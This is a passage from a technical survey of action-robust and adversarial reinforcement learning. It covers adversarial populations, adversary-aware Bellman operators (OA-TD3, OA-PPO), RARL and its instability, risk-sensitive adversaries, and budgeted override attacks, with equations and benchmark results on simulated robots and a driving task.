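None of the 2019 tests measured the agent's return against the worst adversary, which is the return the theory guarantees. A more direct test is to freeze the trained agent and train a new adversary against it. With the agent frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the rewards reversed, so any reinforcement learning method can train it. This test gives only an upper limit on the agent's guaranteed return, because a better adversary might lower the return further.

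Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, ran this kind of test on a version of the noisy model in which the adversary's action is added to the agent's. They found that agents trained against a single adversary were highly exploitable by new ones. Training against a single adversary also did not consistently make agents more robust to changes in mass and friction.

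They illustrate the problem with the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the same direction in a given state, the robot learns to lean into that wind. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may become unstable.

The small game in which the reward is minus the square of the executed action shows the size of the effect. At $\alpha=0.1$, if the adversary always plays 1 in training, the agent learns to play −1/9, which makes the executed action 0 and earns the maximum reward, 0. If a new adversary plays −1, the executed action becomes −0.2 and the agent earns −0.04. Always playing 0 would have guaranteed the agent at least −0.01, so the learned policy's worst case is four times as bad as necessary.

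Vinitsky and colleagues address this by training a population of adversaries and drawing one at random for each episode. If the agent learns to cancel one adversary, another can gain by pushing the other way. In the small game, a population of two adversaries that play −1 and 1 reproduces the adversary's equilibrium mixed policy, so the agent learns to play 0.

Training against a population of adversaries doesn't help when the agent itself has to randomise, as in the squared-reward game. Vinitsky and colleagues' agent is a single network with Gaussian noise, which can't represent the mixture needed there.

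They tested the method on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah with ten seeds. They chose settings more carefully than Tessler and colleagues, using one set of masses and frictions for tuning and eight separate tasks for the final test. They also warn against choosing settings by the agent's return against its training adversary, since a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak. Agents trained against a population of adversaries were more robust in all three domains and held up against new adversaries.

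The population did about as well as domain randomisation, in which the designer varies the simulator's mass and friction during training. This is a strong result because the domain-randomised agents had trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that Vinitsky and colleagues used for tuning. It also suggests that an adversary is most useful when the designer doesn't know which properties of the robot will vary, since varying known properties directly may work just as well.

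### How researchers measure action robustness now

Researchers still use the two models as baselines. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), on keeping drones apart when someone interferes with them, compares its method with DDPG versions of both. However, two 2026 papers measure the effect of disturbed actions without an adversary choosing the disturbances.

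In *SafeExplorer* (July 2026), Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues study a counterpart of the PR-MDP in which the second controller helps the agent. It takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a safe region and steers it back towards standing upright. To test how well the method tolerates unreliable actions, they added Gaussian noise to every action of both controllers on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

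| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4609 ± 1062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1863 ± 542 | 1659 ± 1807 |

Noise of 0.05 makes no clear difference, but noise of 0.10 lowers the reward by 39%. These scores can't be compared with the HalfCheetah scores from 2019, because Daneshmand and colleagues used their own version of the task. They also trained new agents at each noise level, so the table shows how well an agent can learn when its actions are noisy. An agent trained without noise and then exposed to it might do worse.

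*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, provides a broader set of tests in which simulated robot hands play the piano. The tests disturb the actions at every step with Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift, each at sizes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. They can also disturb the observations, the rewards, gravity, the friction between fingers and keys, and the starting positions of the hands. A shared set of tests is useful because earlier researchers mostly designed their own, which makes results hard to compare. Two other recent benchmark suites, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium, have the same purpose.

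Xu and colleagues found that disturbed actions and starting positions did the most harm to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. This ranking depends on how large they made each disturbance, since there is no natural way to equate a change in gravity with an action error of 0.10.

They also compared five algorithms on a two-handed piece, Debussy's *Clair de Lune*, with Gaussian noise on the actions. The two that held up best were A2P-SAC, which is designed to withstand adversarial changes to its actions, and SAC, the standard algorithm it is based on. SAC has no adversary but rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Its good result is another sign that the choice of learning algorithm can matter a great deal for this kind of robustness, with or without an adversary.

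Testing with random noise reveals very little about the worst case when there are many motors. Two piano-playing hands have 45 action dimensions. Suppose that in each dimension an error in one direction does harm and an error in the other helps. Independent noise would push all 45 in the harmful direction about once in 35 trillion steps, while an adversary with the same limit on the size of each error could do so at every step.

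## Planning against the worst bounded perturbation without training an adversary

Training an adversary network adds a second learning problem, and an agent trained against a poor adversary can be easy to exploit. If the disturbances are small, the agent can search for the most harmful one directly each time it updates its Q-values. Nie, Fu and colleagues take this approach in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025).

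In the action-adversarial MDP, the agent picks an action $a$, the adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$, and the robot executes $a+\delta$. Each component of $\delta$ is at most $d$ in absolute value. If motor commands run from −1 to 1 and $d=0.2$, the adversary can shift every command by up to a tenth of its range in either direction.

In a simple problem with one decision, the reward equals the executed action up to 0.5, then falls nine times as steeply as it rose. Without an adversary, the agent should aim for 0.5. If an adversary can shift the action by up to $d=0.1$, aiming there could lead to an executed action of 0.6 and a reward of −0.4. Aiming for 0.42 gives the best worst-case reward, because the two extreme executed actions, 0.32 and 0.52, both earn 0.32.

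### The worst shift inside the target

For longer problems, Nie and colleagues define an adversary-aware Bellman operator, which evaluates a fixed policy $\pi$ under the worst perturbations:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{|\delta_i|\le d}\;\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $a$ is the action the robot executes now, and the minimum covers what the adversary may do at the next step. Applying the operator repeatedly extends this to all later steps, so the result accounts for an adversary that accepts a small loss now to cause a big one later.

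This works without a second policy because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP when the agent's policy is fixed, so its best choice in each state is the perturbation with the lowest Q-value. The adversary doesn't need its own data, since the outcome depends only on the sum $a+\delta$. If the agent has executed 0.6, it already has data on what happens when an adversary pushes 0.5 up to 0.6. For the same reason, Q(κ) learned about attacks without experiencing any.

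Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed a close predecessor of this operator in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. Their method, WocaR-RL, addresses attacks on what the agent observes, and its minimum runs over all the actions that a false observation could make the policy choose. In an appendix, they note that replacing this set with the actions an attacker could cause directly would cover attacks on actions too. Nie and colleagues work out and test that case, and add theorems about improving the policy.

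### What the theorems need

According to the first theorem, the operator is a contraction whose fixed point is the policy's value against its strongest adversary. The proof is sound for any fixed policy if $\gamma<1$ and rewards are bounded because, as with Q(κ), taking a minimum can't magnify errors and the discount shrinks them.

The second result concerns a new policy that, in every state, does at least as well as the old one against the worst shift at the next step, when the old policy is used afterwards. The new policy's guaranteed return is then at least as high in every state. Nie and colleagues write their update as a maximum averaged over starting states, but the proof requires the maximum in each state, and a neural network that improves the average can still get worse in some states.

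According to the third theorem, alternating evaluation and improvement converges to the optimal policy, but the proof contains a mistake. The proof shows that when the policy stops changing, each state's value is $\max_a\min_\delta Q(s,a+\delta)$. It then replaces this with $\min_\delta\max_a Q(s,a+\delta)$ without justification. The second expression lets the agent see the shift before choosing, so the agent can usually cancel it. In the one-decision problem, the first expression is 0.32 and the second is 0.5, which is the value without an adversary.

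The theorem still holds if the maximum over the agent's policies stays outside the minimum over perturbations. Each round then shrinks the gap between the guaranteed return and the optimum to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the guaranteed return converges even if the policy never stops improving. The limiting policy is the robust policy of the game if the agent may randomise, and the best deterministic policy if it may only pick single actions.

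The order of play is also an advantage over the policy iteration of Tessler and colleagues, in which the agent replied to an imperfect adversary, so the intermediate returns were too optimistic. Because the adversary replies to the agent here, every intermediate value is a guarantee, as long as the minimum is exact.

### OA-TD3

TD3 is a more stable successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. OA-TD3 adds a third, adversary-aware critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}$. With batches of stored experience, it repeats these steps:

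1. Update the two ordinary critics as in TD3.
2. Search for the shift $\delta^*$ that most lowers $Q_{\text{adv}}$ at the next state and action, and move $Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta^*)$.
3. Every second round, search for the worst shift at the current state and adjust the actor $\mu$ to raise

$$\omega\,Q(s,\mu(s))+(1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\mu(s)+\delta^*).$$

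The search uses projected gradient descent. It takes $K$ small steps, between 15 and 20 in the experiments, in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate, and cuts off any component that goes beyond $d$:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta-\tfrac{d}{K}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta Q_{\text{adv}}),\,-d,\,d\big).$$

(The appendix of Nie and colleagues has a plus sign here, which would find the most helpful shift.)

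The weight $\omega$, between 0.4 and 0.6, balances ordinary return against return under attack. The theorems apply only to $\omega=0$. At $\omega=0.5$, losing one unit of guaranteed return improves the actor's objective if ordinary return rises by more than one unit.

The two goals can pull the actor's weights in opposing directions. When the two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ form an angle of more than 90 degrees, OA-TD3 applies a method from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

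$$g_1\leftarrow g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,$$

and likewise for $g_2$, using the original $g_1$. For example, if $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, their plain average is $(0.5,0.5)$, which helps the first goal and does nothing for the second. The projected gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and their average, $(0.5,1)$, helps both.

The method can also stop too early. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses it reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and the update is zero. In the one-decision problem, if the agent is aiming for 0.45, the gradient for ordinary reward pushes the aim higher and the gradient for robustness pushes it lower. The two cancel, so the agent stays at 0.45, where it guarantees only 0.05. The plain weighted sum with $\omega=0.5$ would take it to 0.42. Yu and colleagues argue that exact opposition is unlikely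 in practice, because gradients from random batches are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the method also lacks a clear objective at each step.

### OA-PPO

PPO trains a policy that randomises. It raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, measured by an advantage $A(s,a)$, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. OA-PPO replaces the advantage with

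$$\omega\,A(s,a)+(1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta^*).$$

Because this combines the goals before computing a gradient, OA-PPO doesn't use the projection.

The formula mixes two scales. An advantage is near zero on average, but a Q-value can be in the hundreds for every action in a good state. Subtracting the state's average from $Q_{\text{adv}}$ would leave the comparison between actions unchanged and probably make the updates less noisy.

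OA-PPO also assumes a stronger adversary than the operator does. The operator uses one shift for the whole policy, whereas OA-PPO searches for the worst shift for each sampled action, as if the adversary had seen that action.

### Returns with and without attack

Nie and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots, with at least ten training runs per method. They tested each policy with its actions unchanged and under four attacks: uniform random shifts, random shifts of full size, the shift that minimises an ordinary critic's value estimate, and the shift that minimises an adversary-aware critic's value estimate. The last attack was the strongest. For the attacks that used critics, they trained new critics for each policy.

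Each cell below gives the return without attack, then under the strongest attack. The limit $d$ was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the others. "Trained adversary" is the better of Tessler and colleagues' two methods in each case.

| Task | Base algorithm | Base alone | Base with random noise in training | Trained adversary | Adversary-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
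| Walker2d | TD3 | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |
| Ant | PPO | 2964 / −114 | 2760 / 58 | – | 3135 / 523 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4324 / 1319 | 4366 / 899 | – | 4705 / 1936 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3180 / 1473 | 3108 / 1773 | – | 3413 / 2575 |

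The adversary-aware versions did best in every row, with and without attack. But under the strongest attack, OA-TD3's lead over the runner-up on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah is smaller than the standard errors. Its lead is clearer under the attack on the ordinary critic, where, for example, it earned 4928 on Ant and TD3 earned 3435.

The "trained adversary" column is weak evidence about whether training an adversary is worthwhile, because on Ant and HalfCheetah those agents were far behind even without an attack. They used the settings recommended in 2019 for AR-DDPG, which builds on an older algorithm than TD3.

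Without the gradient projection, OA-TD3's returns under the strongest attack fall to 2127 on Ant, 1068 on Walker2d, 812 on Hopper and 2954 on HalfCheetah. These are still higher than plain TD3's returns on Ant, Walker2d and Hopper, and about equal on HalfCheetah. Surprisingly, they are almost the same as the returns of TD3 trained with random noise, so the adversary-aware critic alone protects TD3 against this attack about as well as training with random noise does.

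OA-PPO has no projection, so it provides better evidence for the critic itself. Nie and colleagues compared it with a version that looks for the worst shift using an ordinary critic, which assumes that only one action will be disturbed. On Hopper, under the strongest attack, that version scored 1852 and OA-PPO scored 2575, so planning for later attacks seems to matter.

Even the best policies lose much of their return at the perturbation strength they trained for. On Walker2d, OA-TD3's return falls by 75% at $d=0.2$ but by only 13% at $d=0.1$, where TD3's falls by 37%. Designers may therefore want to train with a larger $d$ than they expect to face. In Nie and colleagues' tests at $d=0.2$, policies trained with $d$ between 0.2 and 0.25 performed best.

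In a small maze, a ball trained with TD3 takes a short path close to the walls, while one trained with OA-TD3 stays farther from them. These paths are continuous versions of the two paths in cliff walking.

Training without an adversary network doesn't save computing time here. On Walker2d, OA-TD3 took 5.41 hours and TD3 took 1.87 hours for the same number of steps, and the gradient searches account for most of the difference. OA-TD3 matched TD3's ordinary return in about half as many steps, but that still took 2.70 hours.

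### A search that only goes downhill

The theorems assume an exact minimum, but gradient descent finds only a local one. The search fails when the agent is near an edge, where it most needs an accurate worst case. In the one-decision problem, suppose the agent aims for 0.45 and the search starts from $\delta=0$. The reward rises to the right, so the search goes left and returns a worst case of 0.35. The true worst case is 0.05, on the steep side. Given the wrong estimate, the agent has no reason to aim lower and moves up to 0.5, where its true worst case is −0.4.

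A neural critic would smooth the edge, which might make the search reverse direction in time. Starting from several random points would also help. But any error carries over into later targets. If the search misses the minimum by up to $x$ in every state, the estimated guarantee can be too high by $x/(1-\gamma)$, or $100x$ with the discount factor of 0.99 in these experiments.

The critic's estimates can also be wrong for the shifts that the search does find. OA-TD3 explores with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. On Walker2d, which has six motors, this noise would push all six by 0.2 or more in a given combination of directions about once in 7 billion steps, and training lasts a million. Experience from earlier policies adds some variety, but the critic still has to extrapolate to many of the worst combinations.

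Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, avoid the downhill search with EAR-DDPG, a method for the NR-MDP. It evaluates the critic in parallel on adversary actions that set each motor to one extreme or the other, then takes the lowest value. In the one-decision problem, this would check both 0.35 and 0.55 and find the steep side.

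Kim and Shibuya argue that for a small $\alpha$ the critic's minimum lies at a corner of the perturbation range, because the critic is either almost linear or convex in the action. "Convex" should be "concave", since a convex function can have its minimum inside the range. The argument works if the agent's chosen action is at a local maximum of the critic, but a corner search can miss a narrow obstacle in the middle of the range.

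On Hopper, EAR-DDPG took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 6.54 for AR-DDPG when it updated the agent and adversary equally often. The two were about equally robust to changes in body mass. Hopper has three motors and therefore only 8 corners. Each extra motor doubles the number of corners, so the method soon becomes impractical for more complicated robots.

### Attackers with the same blind spot

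The strongest attack that Nie and colleagues test uses the same operator and the same kind of gradient search as the defence, with 30 steps. If the search fails to find a dangerous shift in training, the attack may fail to find it too. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, they don't test the finished agent against a separate adversary policy trained against it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) runs such a test on its own method, training a new adversary against each frozen agent.

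Testing an agent against one new adversary may not be enough to show that it is robust. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested each of its agents against 2,328 learned attackers that altered the agent's observations. The most harmful attacker settings often differed between kinds of agent, so an agent can look robust simply because nobody tuned the attacker to it.

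In these tests, the return of WocaR-RL, the predecessor of OA-TD3, fell from 5666 to −89 on HalfCheetah and from 6403 to 185 on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues left out the term that normally keeps its actions steady when observations change, so they didn't test the complete method. The results still show that a worst-case critic alone can be a weak defence, at least against false observations.

The Advis method needs neither an adversary nor an extra critic. It estimates the return under attack from ordinary training runs, giving more weight to runs whose actions an attacked policy would likely have taken. On HalfCheetah, its return was 4781 without attack and 4111 against its strongest attacker.

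### One action where a mixture is better

OA-TD3's actor outputs a single action, which can guarantee less reward than randomizing, as in the squared-reward game. Suppose the simulator clips executed actions to $[-1, 1]$ and $d=0.2$. An agent that always picks 1 can be pushed to 0.8, so its guaranteed reward is 0.64. If it picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, a push that lowers the reward for one action leaves the reward for the other at 1, so the guaranteed expected reward rises to 0.82.

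OA-PPO wouldn't find this mixture either. Its search evaluates each sampled action separately, so −1 and 1 each score 0.64 and mixing them doesn't raise the score. PPO's usual Gaussian policy also couldn't represent a mixture of two opposite extremes.

As in the NR-MDP, a deterministic policy loses value only if the adversary can't see the chosen action. Nie and colleagues' experiments don't show how large this loss is for walking robots, because none of their agents could learn a mixture of opposite actions.

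### The same limit in every state

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that real disturbances may vary in strength, while their $d$ stays fixed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed strength also matters for learning. An agent can recover from a strong push on open ground, but the same push on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but otherwise it never reaches the other side and learns nothing about how to cross.

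One solution is to weaken the attack in dangerous states, so that the agent can still achieve a chosen share of the gap between the undisturbed and the worst-case return. Agents trained this way coped with a wider range of disturbance strengths than agents trained at one fixed strength. Weakening the attack helps training but gives up the guarantee for a fixed $d$, because real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, don't weaken when the agent is in a dangerous state.

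A designer can also wait until after training to choose the perturbation strength. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained networks unchanged and plan at every step with a learned model of the robot. The planner simulates possible actions, uses one to three gradient steps to shift each predicted state in the most harmful direction, and picks the action that does well despite these shifts. It disturbs states instead of actions, so it can represent pushes that no motor could produce.

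This made agents more robust to changes such as a heavier torso on Hopper and different damping on Reacher, a simulated arm. On Reacher, planning without any disturbance provided a significant part of the gain. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that their search minimises the ordinary value of a state, not its value under continued attack. OA-PPO did better than its counterpart with the ordinary critic, so this shortcut may reduce robustness. However, it lets the designer change the limit without retraining the agent.

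## Adversaries with other powers: outside forces, limited attacks and removed actions

In the PR-MDP and related models, the adversary can cause only effects that one of the agent's own actions would cause. The earlier RARL method, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), does not have this restriction because it gives the adversary its own actions.

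### Forces on the body

In RARL, the agent controls a simulated robot's joints while the adversary applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as Hopper's foot or both of Walker2D's feet. Pinto and colleagues compare two players sharing the same controls to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. With separate actions, the designer can direct the adversary at the robot's weak points, or let it do things the agent can't, such as suddenly changing the friction.

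RARL is set up as a zero-sum Markov game in which the next state depends on both the agent's action and the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues look for the game's Nash equilibrium, which may require mixed policies because the payoff doesn't split into one term per player as it does in the PR-MDP. The designer sets the largest force the adversary may use, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

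Training alternates between two stages:

1. Freeze the adversary and improve the agent for several rounds.
2. Freeze the agent and improve the adversary for several rounds.

AR-DDPG later used a similar alternation, with one critic for both players.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, the standard algorithm RARL uses to update each player. Without disturbances, RARL had a higher average return on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D. The best RARL policy beat the best TRPO policy by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2D, but the best policies were about equal on the other tasks. RARL's policies also performed better under changed masses and friction, and against new adversaries trained against the frozen agents. Later tests by Vinitsky and colleagues were less favourable to training against a single adversary.

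### Why taking turns can fail

Alternating best replies cycle forever in matching pennies if the players can't randomise. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that alternation can also fail when a deterministic equilibrium exists. In their example, the state $x$ is a single number that the agent wants to keep near zero, like the tilt of a pole. If the agent pushes with $u$ and the adversary with $w$, the next state and the agent's cost are

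$$x'=2.7x-0.45u-0.15w,\qquad \text{cost}=x^2+u^2-2.07w^2.$$

The agent minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for pushing, which takes the place of a limit on its force. At equilibrium, the agent plays $u=5.50x$ and the adversary plays $w=-0.88x$, and the tilt shrinks to 36% of its previous size at each step.

Suppose the agent starts with $u=4.6x$. Without an adversary, the tilt shrinks to 63% of its previous value at each step. But if the adversary replies with $w=-2.47x$, the tilt never shrinks. Each step then adds a penalty of $22.2x^2$ for the agent and only $12.6x^2$ for the adversary, so the agent's net penalty grows without limit. The adversary has no finite best reply, and improving its reply makes the system unstable.

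A more cautious start can fail too. If the agent starts with $u=6.6x$, the adversary's best reply is $w=2.56x$, and the tilt still shrinks. But if the adversary is then held fixed while the agent replies, the agent can keep the tilt constant by weakening its push to $u=2.92x$. The agent's penalty is then $9.6x^2$ per step, while the adversary's is $13.6x^2$. The agent therefore gains from keeping the pole tilted, and its training leads it to stop stabilising the system.

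RARL limits the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so costs can't grow without bound in exactly this way. But a best reply to a fixed opponent may still be a terrible policy against any other.

Zhang and colleagues propose updating the agent by one small step, then finding the adversary's full best reply before the next step. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium in problems with linear motion and quadratic costs, with an error that falls in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ agent updates. The initial policy must already keep the worst-case cost finite, as $u=6.6x$ does and $u=4.6x$ doesn't. They also describe how to repair an unsuitable initial policy by reducing how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. In their simulations, even updating both players at once usually worked after this repair.

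*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also models the order of play. The agent is the leader and chooses its policy first, accounting for the adversary's response.

### An adversary that avoids causing falls

A strong adversary can knock a robot over so often that the robot hardly ever practises walking. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) addresses this with a method called QARL, in which the adversary makes many mistakes at first and gradually becomes more rational. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026) builds on QARL with a method called RACER.

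RACER changes the adversary's reward from $-r$ to

$$-\big(r+\mathcal R(s)\big),$$

where $r$ is the agent's reward and $\mathcal R(s)\ge0$ measures how close the robot is to losing control. For a simulated walker, the risk rises when its torso drops below a height of 1.2, when it leans, or when its speed exceeds 2. The adversary therefore loses reward when the robot is about to fall. The idea is that it should disturb a stable robot but leave an unstable one alone. Strictly, the formula goes further, since the adversary would gain by helping a falling robot back up. The speed term does the opposite in a running task, because it gives the adversary an extra reason to slow the robot down.

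The two rewards no longer add up to zero, so the guarantee of the zero-sum game no longer holds. In the two-route problem, the original adversary earns 100 by pushing the agent off the ledge and −10 by letting it pass. If a fall carries a risk penalty of more than 110, the adversary prefers to let the agent pass. An agent trained against it would learn to take the ledge, which is the mistake that robust training should prevent. A milder penalty might still help an agent early in training, but the designer then has to test the trained agent against an adversary without the penalty.

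RACER's other change concerns the two critics in SAC, the algorithm it uses for both players. Like TD3, SAC uses the lower of the two estimates, so strong disagreement makes its targets too pessimistic. RACER adds a penalty on the disagreement,

$$\lambda\,\frac{(Q_1-Q_2)^2}{4S},$$

where $S$ is the average size of the Q-values and $\lambda=0.0001$.

This penalty seems far too small to matter. Both critics learn from the same target, so if they differ by $D$, their ordinary squared errors already add up to at least $D^2/2$. When the average Q-value is at least 1 in magnitude, the penalty is at most 1/20,000 of that sum. The differences between the tested settings look more like chance than an effect of the penalty. On Walker-Run, the return was 214 with no penalty, 264 with $\lambda=0.0001$, 205 with $\lambda=0.001$ and 216 with $\lambda=0.01$, with standard deviations of about 50.

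The main test freezes each trained agent and trains a new adversary against it. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

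RACER has the highest average on every task, but with five seeds none of its leads is clear. In a separate Walker-Run comparison, weakening the attacks in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk, while strengthening them there badly destabilised training. These results support the risk term more than the critic penalty.

### One override, used at the worst moment

A fixed slip probability is a poor model of an attacker who can interfere only a few times. With $\alpha=0.1$, an agent slips 10 times on average in 100 steps, and the chance that it never slips is about 0.00003. The adversary in this model also can't choose when to act. A real attacker might manage only one intervention before somebody notices, but could wait for the best moment.

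Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) model this kind of limit in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. Their adversary may change the rewards and transition probabilities at up to a fixed number of steps. It sees the agent's action before deciding whether to intervene, and the agent learns afterwards whether the adversary intervened.

The current state is no longer enough to predict what will happen, because the danger depends on how many interventions remain. The remedy is to make that number part of the state. Let $n$ be the number of overrides left, where an override replaces the agent's action with any other. Backward induction then gives

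$$V_t(s,n)=\max_a\min\Big\{Q_t(s,a,n),\;\min_b Q_t(s,b,n-1)\Big\}$$

for $n\ge1$, where the last argument of $Q_t$ is the number of overrides left after the current step. With $n=0$, this becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. The first term in the braces is what happens if the adversary waits, and the second is what happens if it uses an override. Since the players move in turn and both know $n$, neither has to randomise.

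In the two-route problem, the values are

| Where the agent is | No overrides left | One left | Two left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Detour | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Start | 10 | 6 | −100 |

An adversary with one override does better to save it for the second step, when using it makes the ledge worth −100 and the detour worth 6. The agent therefore takes the detour and earns 6. If the adversary instead changed the agent's route at the start, the agent would finish undisturbed and earn 8 or 10. Seeing the intended action doesn't help the adversary here, because the result of an override doesn't depend on the action it replaces.

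An adversary can reduce the agent's reward more by saving an override than by using it immediately. Suppose the agent faces the two-route problem twice in a row, and the adversary has one override for both rounds. If the adversary uses it in the first round, the agent earns 6 on the detour, then safely takes the ledge for 10, earning 16 in total. If the adversary waits, the agent takes the detour both times and earns 8 and then 6, or 14 in total.

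The budget model ignores how likely an override is. In a PR-MDP the agent takes the ledge when $\alpha$ is below 1/54, but with a budget of one it takes the detour even if an override almost never happens. With a budget of two, the worst case is −100 on either route, so the agent has no reason to prefer the detour. A designer therefore has to choose the budget carefully.

Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing the budget. If slips are independent and have probability 0.1 at each of 100 steps, a budget of 18 covers all of them with probability at least 95%. This choice is safe but very pessimistic, since random slips won't all come at the worst moments. In a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days and occasionally has a rush of customers, planning for roughly the expected number of rushes worked better. It did about as well as a policy that knew the probability of a rush.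 Planning for no rushes or for one every day did worse.

### When the adversary must commit in advance

The problem changes if the adversary must choose where to intervene before the agent starts. In the two-route problem, the agent can then gain by randomising. If it takes the ledge with probability $p$, it expects $8-108p$ when the adversary has chosen the ledge and $6+4p$ when the adversary has chosen the detour. The two are equal at $p=1/56$, where the agent expects 6.07 instead of 6. (Choosing the start would hurt the agent less.)

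The gap between deterministic and randomized policies is much larger in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024). In one example, two actions each earn 1, and the adversary may reduce one of these rewards to 0. Any deterministic policy guarantees only 0, but choosing each action half the time guarantees 0.5.

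Commitment also makes the problem harder to solve. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the robust policy is NP-hard in general, but tractable if only the rewards can change and the agent may randomise. Wu and colleagues show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two steps and a single reward that can change. Backward induction fails because the adversary can't adapt to the agent's route, so the states can't be treated one at a time.

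Making the remaining budget part of the state avoids this difficulty, and the table of values grows only in proportion to the budget. Grand-Clément treats a more general version as a turn-based game, and *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) uses the same idea when both players have a limited number of actions.

### An attacker that cares only about crashes

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, train a simulated car to turn left across traffic while an attacker may interfere in at most 5 of the 30 steps. The attacker slightly falsifies the car's observations to make it accelerate or brake at a particular rate, so this is close to an attack on actions. The attacker receives the number of remaining attacks as an input. Unlike the agent of Mannor and colleagues, the car doesn't observe this number, so it can't drive less cautiously once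 the attacks are used up.

The car's reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it crashes. The attacker gets 1 for a crash and nothing otherwise. This makes the game general-sum, meaning one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would also gain by slowing the car, and it might use its few attacks to do that instead of causing crashes.

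The drawback is that a general-sum game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the chain-store game, for example, the newcomer earns 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other. An equilibrium policy also isn't guaranteed to work against an attacker with other aims. A car trained against one attacker may avoid crashes but still be easy for another to bring to a standstill.

Wei and colleagues' method, CARRL, alternates between training the car and training the attacker, as RARL does, and adds two defences. With so few attacks, attacked steps would be rare in the training data, so CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also limits how much the policy may change when an attacker falsifies the car's observations.

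The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision for three limits on how far the attacker could shift each observation. SAC_Lag is SAC with a safety constraint, and DARRL is an earlier method trained against attacks at every step.

| Method | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Speed without attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC | 10.8 | 56.7 | 87.0 | 90.8 | 12.81 |
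| SAC_Lag | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 12.73 |
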